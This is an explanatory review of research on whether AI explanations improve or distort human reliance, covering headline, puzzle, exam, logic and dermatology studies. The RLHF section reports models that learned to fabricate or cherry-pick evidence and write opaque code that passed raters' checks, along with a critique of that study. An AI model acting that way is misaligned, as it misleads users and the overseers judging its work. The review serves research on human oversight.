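The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones, needs more caution. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, and they measured persuasion by how much people's ratings changed. Someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much after an honest explanation but can lower it a lot after a deceptive one. The trivia results have a separate problem, because one of the paper's examples of a deceptive explanation says that a plane's black box is bright orange, which is true.

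Explanations do not always increase trust. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. Participants rated eleven kinds of response, including some with no justification and some with a deliberately false one. When they rated responses one at a time, trust was nearly 4 out of 5 throughout and did not differ significantly between the kinds. When they ranked responses side by side, they preferred those with explanations and placed the false justifications lower. A headline has no single right answer, so the study measured stated trust, not mistakes. Still, it suggests that people notice a bad explanation more easily when they can compare it with a better one, and most assistants show only one response at a time.

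### The appearance of a mind at work

Unlike a plain list of reasons, reasoning traces and summaries also read like a person's thoughts. Suppose Marta's tax assistant shows a line about checking the exception for people with no other place of work. She may well conclude that it has considered her case carefully, whether or not the check affected the refusal.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that text that looks like reasoning makes it possible for readers to defer to a system, but is not enough on its own to make them do so. Phrases about assuming, reconsidering and concluding lead readers to treat the system as something that thinks. But people would not trust someone to calculate a drug dose merely because that person can think. To defer, readers must also believe that the system knows more than they do, and AI's reputation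 for machine precision and superhuman performance encourages that belief. Readers can then accept the system's reasons instead of using them to help weigh the evidence themselves. They may also assume that a system that reasons well about one task is competent at others, as a skilled person often would be.

Lack and colleagues ran no experiment, and direct evidence for their account is thin. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Liao and Sundar that offers some support. In the study, 477 people asked a chatbot a health question and got false information. They found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational, even when it claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar suggest that a conversational manner weakens people's usual assumption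 that machines lack human intuition. But they varied the chatbot's tone and not the reasons it gave, so the result is more about the effect of seeming human than the effect of seeming to reason.

Some of Sharma and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. One kind of response gave no reasons and only opened with a claim that the model had thought carefully. Participants ranked it below the responses with explanations, and some said the claim to have "thought long and deeply" made them distrust it. It is an open question whether a full reasoning trace also puts readers off or has the effect that Lack and colleagues expect. An experiment could test this by giving readers the same answer and reasons with and without the language of thinking.

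Lack and colleagues think deferring to AI can be reasonable. They compare AI with drugs that doctors prescribe without fully knowing how they work, because good clinical trials have shown that the drugs are effective. By the same standard, Marta could sensibly defer to a tax assistant that had done well in tests on cases like hers, even if it gave no reasons. The danger is that she accepts the appearance of careful reasoning in place of those tests.

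### Training on human approval

Developers can also make explanations more convincing without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If raters approve a wrong answer because its explanation convinces them, the training reinforces the kind of explanation that misled them.

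Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. They trained another to write programs, rewarding it for passing two simple tests that stood in for human ratings. Raters had three minutes to choose between two answers to each story question and could consult the story. They had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

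Raters approved the models' outputs more often after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Wen and colleagues also looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In one set-up with stories, raters accepted 41% of these wrong answers before training and 65% after it, and in the other, 47% before and 70% after. For programs, the share rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to invent evidence or cherry-pick it from the stories, and to write programs that were harder to read and passed the few simple tests that raters tried.

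Later criticism has weakened this result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories off very early during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer. The reward model was given none of the story, so the model being trained had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

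Chandna and colleagues then repeated one of the two story set-ups with the full text and a newer model. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it stayed near 50%. When they used the newer model with the stories cut again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text accounts for much of the difference, but not all. They did not repeat the tests with human raters. In the programming task, the code truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions, and the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect there.

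Wen and colleagues' reply appears in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting texts is common in training software, and that withholding the story imitates raters who have no time to check a long document. Raters' lack of time is a real problem, but a hurried rater can still look up a passage, while their reward model could not.

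The human results still show that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate when the training signal contains almost no information about correctness, but they are poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The critics accept that the risk is real and say it has occurred in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

### Whether persuasion makes decisions worse

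Persuasive explanations can help readers when the assistant is usually right, because a reader who accepts more of its answers will usually make more correct decisions. In the earlier example, where the assistant got 80 of 100 answers right, the reader made 78 correct decisions with explanations and 76 without them.

However, with the explanations, she could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They raised her acceptance of right answers from 80% to 95%, and of wrong answers from 40% to 90%. If she moved to a harder subject, where only 40 of the assistant's 100 answers were right, the same acceptance rates would give her 68 correct decisions without explanations and 44 with them. Her reduced ability to spot wrong answers can also matter on the easier subject if one wrong answer, such as a missed tumour, does more harm than several right ones do good.

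*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how persuasive explanations affect decisions. Half of the 320 participants used US census data to predict whether a person's income was above a certain threshold, and the other half predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. For each case, participants saw a table of facts about the person and GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of participants saw nothing else. The rest also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. Everyone made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

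The researchers preregistered three hypotheses, that more persuasive explanations would lower accuracy, make people follow the AI more often, and worsen confidence calibration. The results supported none of these as stated. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups (p = 0.44), and the researchers found no evidence of a substantial effect on calibration. Explanations did affect how often people followed the AI, but more persuasive wording apparently did not add to the effect. Only the neutral explanations produced a significant increase over the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The somewhat persuasive ones came close, and the extremely persuasive ones had less effect.

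The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to pick up chance patterns. In one of them, participants who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they could partly tell right predictions from wrong ones. Explanations made people follow both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. That would explain why people relied on the AI more without becoming more accurate. An equal increase for both should still have raised accuracy a little, because right predictions were more common, but an experiment of this size could easily fail to detect such a small gain.

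Participants also took longer to decide after extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared. About 30% of participants who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw a persuasive one, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Other experiments have found that explanations improve decisions. Leichtmann and colleagues (2024), cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that people made better decisions with explanations in a mushroom-picking task at a public art festival. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited by Danry and colleagues, found that explanations reduced over-reliance. So even if explanations persuade readers in one experiment, that is no reason to expect them to do harm in every task. Their effect probably depends largely on whether readers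 can compare the stated reasons with the case in front of them.

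## When an explanation helps a reader catch a wrong answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they make the answer easier to check. Suppose an AI has to say whether there is a way through a maze. If it only answers yes, a person has to believe it or solve the maze. If it also draws a path, the person can see within seconds whether the path crosses a wall. The person then needs to solve only the mazes where the drawn path fails. Together, the person and the AI can do better than either would alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person.

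Fok compares the maze to the NP-complete problems of computer science, whose solutions are slow to find with any known method but quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once.

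Even in the maze, checking a path can confirm an answer but can't refute it. If the path crosses a wall, there may still be another way through. A small change to the question can also make the path useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to name the nearest. A path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away, so the person still has to search for paths to them. Fok predicts that showing the one path would not improve decisions, but showing the shortest path to each exit would. Marta's tax assistant gave her the equivalent of one path. She can look up the rule about private use, but finding it doesn't tell her whether an exception applies.

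Many AI explanations highlight the words or figures that most influenced an answer. In one of Fok's examples, an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, but a reader who looks only at the highlights won't see that. Highlights work much better when an AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born and marks the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that names Ulm, because that sentence is enough to settle the question.

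An explanation can also expose a bad reason for an answer, as when a model diagnoses cancer from a mark outside the lung. This is a useful warning, but the diagnosis may still be right, so the doctor has to make it again from scratch. In other tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, no explanation could show whether the answer is right, because the outcome depends partly on things nobody knows yet.

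Faithfulness therefore matters little for a single decision. The drawn path is just as useful if the AI found its answer some other way. A complete list of the numbers inside a large model would be faithful but impossible to use. Fok accepts that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do.

Fok supports the theory with 29 results from earlier studies, classified by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. In 21 results, the explanation did not allow verification, and people with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three more, it did not allow verification and people with the AI outperformed both, but they also did so without explanations. In the remaining five, which included mazes and trivia questions, the explanation allowed verification and people with the AI outperformed both. All 29 results fit the theory, but this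 is weaker evidence than it seems because Fok classified the explanations after the results were known. The theory is also nearly true by definition, so it is informative only if someone can tell in advance which explanations readers will be able to check.

### When the AI is no better than its users

The theory was partly a response to disappointing experiments. Researchers had often reported that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that in those studies the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study, people telling fake hotel reviews from real ones were 51% accurate on their own and 75% accurate with the AI, but the AI alone was 87% accurate. Because the AI was more accurate than the people, any explanation that made them follow its advice more often would have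 looked like a success.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the AI highlighted the words that influenced its answer. No automatic method at the time could explain the logic questions well enough, so the researchers based those explanations on a commercial preparation book.

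On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights explaining that answer scored 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on book reviews or logic questions either. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. But on book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about five points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes themselves, and the researchers suspect that participants therefore learned to rely on the AI less.

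The researchers also tried explaining the AI's second choice along with its first. In an adaptive version, they did this only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. When a question has several options, a reader who doubts one answer still has to find the right one.

### Accepting right answers and replacing wrong ones

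A simple formula separates these two ways of being right. Let p be the share of questions that the AI answers correctly. The agreement rate is the share of its correct answers that readers accept, and the recovery rate is the share of its wrong answers that they replace with the right one. Then:

accuracy with AI = p × agreement rate + (1 − p) × recovery rate

The formula is exact if each question has one right answer, because a reader can reach that answer only by accepting it from the AI or by correcting the AI. An explanation that raises one rate and lowers the other may therefore help with one AI and hurt with another.

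Fok gives an example in which detecting every error is not enough to produce correct answers. Avery can identify 80% of a set of images alone and Blake 50%, while the AI identifies only 10%. Its explanations are so easy to check that both people always know whether it is right. They accept all of its correct answers (a 100% agreement rate). When it is wrong, Avery gives the correct answer 80% of the time and Blake 50% (their recovery rates). Avery's overall accuracy is therefore 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%, and Blake's is 55%. Both show perfect appropriate reliance, but Blake often replaces one wrong answer with another.

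Fok objects to judging reliance by how each answer turned out. Suppose a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. Fok would call reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right, given what the person can know at the time. That is a fairer way to judge a reader, but an experiment on explanations still has to count accepted errors, because its purpose is to find out whether the explanation helped readers tell which answers were wrong.

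The formula also shows when a reader improves on the AI. The wrong answers that the reader corrects have to outnumber the right ones that the reader throws away:

(1 − p) × recovery rate > p × (1 − agreement rate)

This becomes harder as the AI improves. If an AI is right 60% of the time, a reader who accepts 90% of its right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones raises accuracy by 14 percentage points, because in every hundred answers the reader corrects 20 wrong ones and discards six right ones. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same reader corrects 2.5 wrong answers in every hundred and discards 9.5 right ones, which is seven points worse than accepting everything.

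### Visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates in two very different tasks. The first used RAVEN puzzles, which show a grid of shapes with one panel missing and eight candidates to fill it.

The researchers first ran a small study to separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer. Each of 27 participants chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their choice each time. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced DCNet, a network built for such puzzles. Seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and seeing the explanation left it almost unchanged at 48.8%. Confidence, on a five-point scale, changed little after the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81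 after the explanation.

In a second study, 100 new participants each solved ten puzzles, in five groups of 20. One group worked without an AI and got 24.6% right. The other four saw an AI's answer, either by itself or with a text explanation, a heatmap or the probability that the AI gave to each candidate. The researchers picked puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. The four groups that saw the AI's answer got 53.5% to 60.5% right, far more than the group without it, but they did not differ significantly from one another.

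Readers of the text explanations accepted 84.2% of the right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Readers who saw probabilities accepted 75.8% of the right answers and recovered from 37.5% of the wrong ones. The formula gives 57.0% for the explanations (0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 16.2%) and 60.5% for the probabilities. The paper also reports 60.5% for the probabilities.

The large difference in recovery rests on few answers. Each group of 20 people saw 80 wrong answers in total. The group given explanations corrected 13, and the group given probabilities corrected 30. The test for differences in recovery across all four groups just missed the usual threshold (p = .055). These two groups also differed in more than the kind of support they received. Claude supplied the answers and explanations for one, DCNet supplied the answers and probabilities for the other, and the researchers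 chose the puzzles separately for each, so DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to see.

If the two sets of rates were real and stayed fixed, the better form of support would depend on how often the AI is right. Compared with probabilities, explanations raise readers' accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI is right and lower it by 21.3 points when it is wrong. The two forms therefore break even when p × 8.4 = (1 − p) × 21.3, where p is the AI's accuracy, or about 72%. Above that accuracy, explanations would lead to more correct decisions, although readers would still miss most of the AI's errors. The rates would probably change, however, since people trust a better AI more and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

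At that level of accuracy, however, both groups would do worse than the AI alone. With these rates, readers of the explanations would do better than the AI only if it were right less than about 51% of the time, and readers of the probabilities only if it were right less than about 61% of the time.

People did not use all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a fixed rule to the answers of the group that saw the probabilities. If the AI's first choice was more than ten percentage points ahead of its second, the rule took the AI's answer, and otherwise it kept the participant's. With this rule, 69.5% of answers were correct, nine points more than the participants had managed by themselves. The researchers set the threshold before they looked at the results, but they have not tried the rule on a new group.

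### Logic questions

The third study gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, again in groups of 20 and with an AI that answered six correctly. This time, explanations helped a great deal.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Agreement rate | Recovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
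| Explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The formula reproduces every figure in the last column. For the model's explanations, it gives 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%. Both rates are higher than for any other form of support, so if they stayed the same, the explanations would have the highest overall figure whatever the AI's accuracy.

The explanations raised people's scores by 24 points compared with seeing the AI's answer alone. Sixteen of those points came from accepting more right answers and eight from correcting more wrong ones. People who saw only the answer rejected or overlooked more than a third of the AI's correct answers, and would have scored higher by accepting everything. The explanations mostly removed this excessive doubt, but people who saw them still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

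The difference in overall accuracy is significant. The paper reports an identical test result for recovery, which is probably a copying mistake, so the strength of the evidence on recovery alone is unclear. The study also had no group that worked without the AI, so it shows that people with explanations beat the AI's 60%, but not that they did better than they would have alone.

Fok had classed the explanations of LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study as ones that don't let a reader verify the answer. Cohen and colleagues' newer result suggests that whether a reader can do so depends on what the explanation contains. They asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, summarizing the option and describing how it related to the argument. A reader could then compare the options. If the AI had chosen wrongly, its comment on the right option might still give the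 reader a reason to switch.

The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' study, in which one of the researchers wrote an argument in favour of each wrong option. So when the AI was wrong, participants presumably read a deliberate defence of its mistake. This could explain why the model's explanations did better than the experts', even if models are not generally better at explaining.

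Probabilities may have failed on the logic questions because they were uninformative. ChatGPT-5 generated a confidence level for each option when prompted, and it often rated one option as almost certain whether or not that option was right. For the puzzles, DCNet computed its probabilities directly, and they were often spread over several candidates.

An earlier version of the paper centred on a "persuasion paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their results, and sometimes make the results worse. The first puzzle study fits that description, but the logic questions contradict it, since explanations there produced the best results of any condition. The current version drops the paradox and concludes, more modestly, that different tasks need different kinds of support.

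The earlier version also proposed that the cause is memory strain, because people have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes, while an explanation of a verbal argument is already in words. This is plausible and agrees with Fok's emphasis on the effort of checking, but the studies did not test it. Different models also wrote the explanations for the two tasks, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause. Their participants were science and engineering students, so people with less practice in such reasoning may benefit less from the same explanations.

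### Reasons for and against the answer

Readers often face questions they cannot solve. A May 2026 experiment imitated this with physics, chemistry and mathematics problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Five groups, each of about 25 people, judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were right. Four of the answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

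One group saw only the AI's answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, or a for-and-against explanation, which gave reasons the answer might be right and reasons it might be wrong. The experiment measured how often participants caught a wrong answer, but not how often they then found the right one, because they did not have to supply it.

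| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 45.8% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| For-and-against explanation | 67.7% | 53.1% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 60.4% |

Because half of the AI's answers were right, the share of wrong answers caught should equal twice the share of correct judgements minus the agreement rate. This gives about 47% for the answer alone, 43% for one-sided explanations, 46% for traces and 53% for for-and-against explanations, all within two points of the figures in the table. The summaries are further off, at 46% instead of 49%.

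Participants accepted about 57% of all answers when given for-and-against explanations, the same as with the answer alone, but more of the answers they accepted were right. This suggests the explanations did not simply make people more suspicious. One-sided explanations raised overall acceptance to 66%.

In the researchers' own results, traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points compared with the answer alone, and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by only four. People with traces made as many correct judgements as people with for-and-against explanations. These figures do not support the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers "regardless of their correctness", and that only for-and-against explanations improve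 people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers also say that only the for-and-against explanation led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones. But the reasoning summaries did both as well, by smaller margins.

The paper measures "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at about 47%, when people saw the answer without an explanation. It was 44% with one-sided explanations and summaries, 42% with traces and 41% with for-and-against explanations. Every kind of explanation therefore reduced false trust, which is hard to reconcile with the warning that traces and one-sided explanations create it. The warning is better supported if it refers to the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which was highest with one-sided explanations, at 58%.

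People caught the largest share of wrong answers with the for-and-against explanation, about seven more in every hundred than with the bare answer. But each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers, so a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Whether for-and-against explanations are better than traces also depends on how often the AI is right. If it were right 80% of the time and the rates in the table stayed the same, people would judge 69% of answers correctly with traces and 65% with for-and-against explanations, compared with 80% if they accepted every answer.

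In one of the paper's examples, the AI had correctly worked out an integral as π²/4 − 2. The reasons given against its answer were mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half, with no claim that the AI had made any of them. A reader who noticed that these objections were hypothetical could take that as a sign that the answer was right. But a reader who can't follow the calculation may find them as worrying as objections that point to an actual mistake.

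The benefit also varied with how well people knew the problem. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. Those who knew the solution immediately did best with the answer alone (80% correct judgements) and worst with the for-and-against explanation (62%). They already had an answer to compare with the AI's, and a list of objections may have made them doubt it.

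People who thought they might solve the problem with more time gained the most from explanations. They judged 47% of answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, 64% with the for-and-against explanation, 62% with traces, 61% with one-sided explanations, and 52% with summaries. People who could not solve the problem also judged 47% correctly with the answer alone, compared with 59% with traces, 57% with summaries or for-and-against explanations, and 51% with one-sided explanations. For this second group, who depend most on the AI, traces did at least as well as for-and-against explanations on both accuracy and false trust. The groups are small and people sorted themselves into them, so the ranking of explanations within each group is uncertain.

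Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, even though a model wrote those from the answer alone, but for only 57% of the traces, which recorded the text the AI produced while reaching its answer. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. Confusing traces more often accompanied wrong answers, so finding a trace unhelpful was a useful sign of error. Having a model rewrite every trace into smooth prose could remove that sign.

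### Finding the faulty step

In the exam experiment, people had to judge an answer as a whole. In a study from September 2026, 50 university students had to find the step where a solution went wrong. GPT-5 solved arithmetic word problems, questions that required combining facts from several texts, and short reasoning puzzles. To vary how the reasoning was laid out, the researchers used six established prompting methods, each of which produces a different format. They then inserted errors into some of the solutions.

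There are six answer formats. The model can answer directly, think step by step (the simplest format with visible reasoning), make a plan and then carry it out, split the question into smaller ones, fill in a general template for that kind of problem, or make five separate attempts and use the most common answer.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Correct step named in faulty solutions |
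|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 11 of 50 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Plan first | 13 of 50 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Smaller questions | 11 of 50 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Template | 7 of 50 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |
| Direct answer | 3 of 50 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Five attempts | 0 of 50 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |

The last column counts only cases where a participant pointed to a particular step. The other five participants saw no difference between the formats or weren't sure which was most helpful.

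The researchers report that the formats people prefer differ from those that help them find errors. The best evidence is that the plan-first format was the most popular, yet people who looked for its faulty step named the wrong one almost half the time. They almost always found the faulty step in plain step-by-step reasoning. A plan may make the faulty step harder to identify because an error in the plan can carry into the steps that follow, but the study did not test this explanation.

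The evidence for the rest of the mismatch is weaker. The plan-first format won the overall vote by only two people, and its lead over the step-by-step format in false alarms was only three judgements. Participants most often chose the format with smaller questions as the easiest for locating errors, and it came second in the test. It also had the highest false-alarm rate, but only by a few cases.

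The paper also warns of high trust combined with low willingness to verify. People leaned towards checking answers in every format, but least in the plan-first format, which they liked best. On a scale from 1 ("definitely verify") to 5 ("would not verify"), the averages ranged from 1.84 for direct answers to 2.64 for plan-first.

Participants noticed errors equally well with all six formats, flagging between 92% and 96% of the faulty solutions. This includes cases where they said they could not determine which step was wrong. In the exam experiment, people caught only about half of the wrong answers. The difference fits Fok's argument, because the students could do the arithmetic or reread the source text themselves, while few people could redo the exam problems.

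The students also had an easier task than most users in other ways. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, and each error they inserted was a local one in an otherwise correct solution. The students knew they were looking for errors, and each saw the same problem six times, so a correct version could reveal the error in another. A user normally gets one explanation and no hint that it contains a mistake.

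## How novices and experts use the same explanation

What readers already know partly determines whether they notice a mistake that nobody has warned them about. A tax adviser who reads the refusal of Marta's deduction knows the subject. A machine-learning researcher knows AI, including that a model can write a smooth justification for a wrong answer. Marta knows the facts of her own case best, such as whether the guest bed is still there and whether she has another place of work. Few people have all three kinds of knowledge. For example, a radiologist may know little about AI, and most AI researchers can't read a scan.

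People who know the case may also know the answer already. In the entrance-exam experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who recognised the solution immediately did best without any explanation. Self-rated expertise is a separate matter. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) uses "experts" for people who consider themselves knowledgeable, whatever their qualifications. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, considering themselves knowledgeable did not protect people from deceptive explanations of false headlines.

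*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* summarizes earlier research in which experts tended to use too little AI advice and novices too much. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Orson Xu, a biomedical informatics researcher at Columbia University, as saying that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the same text to form an opinion. For a less experienced user, Xu says in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". If he is right, adding an explanation to a wrong answer should mislead novices further but do experts little harm.

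### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

The lay people first took a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without the verdict of an image-recognition program. The researchers chose the photographs so that the program was right on 10 of the 12, or 83.3%, which was close to its accuracy in their tests.

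Some participants saw only the program's verdict and its confidence. Others also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the verdict, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. The program could not write, so the researchers had a different model write the explanations. They gave the photograph and the verdict to GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and asked it to justify the verdict.

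With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the change in percentage points for each kind of support.

| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The last column follows from the other two, apart from rounding. For written explanations, (10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) is 7.7 points. For the bare verdict, the same calculation gives 4.7.

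Written explanations did better than the bare verdict overall because the AI was usually right. They added 4.8 points on each image the AI got right and took away 6.5 points on each one it got wrong. In a set of 12 images, the AI got 10 right and 2 wrong, so the gains add up to 48 points and the losses to 13. The explanations would do more harm than good if a mistake on an image the AI got wrong mattered more than about 3.7 times as much as a mistake on one it got right. If both kinds of mistake mattered equally and the gain and loss per image stayed the same, explanations would be better with any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time.

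A ratio of 3.7 is plausible in medicine, since a missed melanoma can kill and a false alarm usually leads to a visit to the doctor. But wrong advice can cause either error. Across all the kinds of support, the AI raised accuracy on harmless moles by 11 points and hardly changed it on melanomas, so its main benefit was to prevent false alarms. The right weight depends on how the written explanations affected each kind of error, which Xu and colleagues don't report.

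The differences between written explanations and the bare verdict are also uncertain. Written explanations produced a larger gain when the AI was right (p = 0.183) and a larger loss when it was wrong (p = 0.108), but neither difference is statistically significant on its own, nor is the difference in the average gain (p = 0.102). Written explanations did significantly widen the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice (p = 0.032), as we would expect if explanations make people follow the AI more, whatever it advises.

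Other results suggest that lay readers did not examine the reasons closely. Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, people with poor written explanations gained roughly 9 to 12 points more than people with poor heatmaps or poorly matched photographs. When the AI was wrong, written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

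GPT-4V's explanations rarely included warning signs that were absent, but they often included signs that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, it mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, with the explanation that one half did not match the other. A lay person can look at the photograph, see some asymmetry and take the claim as confirmed. Judging how much asymmetry is normal in a harmless mole takes experience that a short lesson can't provide.

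### Physicians and rarer diseases

The physicians had a much harder task. They looked at photographs of skin diseases, without patient history, and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Without the AI, they put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised this to 33%.

Clinicians gained the most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and the least from written explanations (17.7 points). Heatmaps and similar photographs each gave a gain of about 21 points. Lay people showed the reverse ranking, and Zewe reports that clinicians performed best without an explanation. But the eight-point difference could easily be due to chance. The paper gives its p-value as 0.268 in the text and 0.205 in a table, and neither is close to significance.

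Written explanations seemed to improve the physicians' calibration. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with them and 0.08 without AI. The improvement persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas the other kinds of support made calibration worse in those cases. Better calibration could be useful even if a physician's first diagnosis is no better, because a physician who can tell when she might be wrong can order a test or refer the patient. But judging by its significance level, the 0.49 correlation is based on only about 26 data points, presumably one for each physician.

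Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the AI's mistakes, and Columbia DBMI's article describes expertise as a firewall. When the AI was wrong, its advice changed physicians' accuracy by at most 2.1 points, whichever kind of support they received.

Accuracy can't show whether the physicians resisted the AI's wrong diagnoses, because they had so little accuracy to lose. They started at 11.5%, compared with about 70% for lay people. Most of their diagnoses were already wrong, and a physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one gets the same score. A measure of resistance would have to count how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

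The physicians also made little use of good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, while their first diagnosis was right 33% of the time. They therefore put the AI's diagnosis first in at most 42% of the cases where it was right (33/79). They listed it more often, since the right diagnosis was among their three suggestions in about 60% of all cases. Some of what looks like resistance to errors may be a general reluctance to put the AI's answer first. That reluctance would have been sensible at the AI's usual accuracy. In the researchers' own tests, it correctly identified an average of only 48% of images across the four main diseases, and they selected the experiment's images to raise that figure to 79%.

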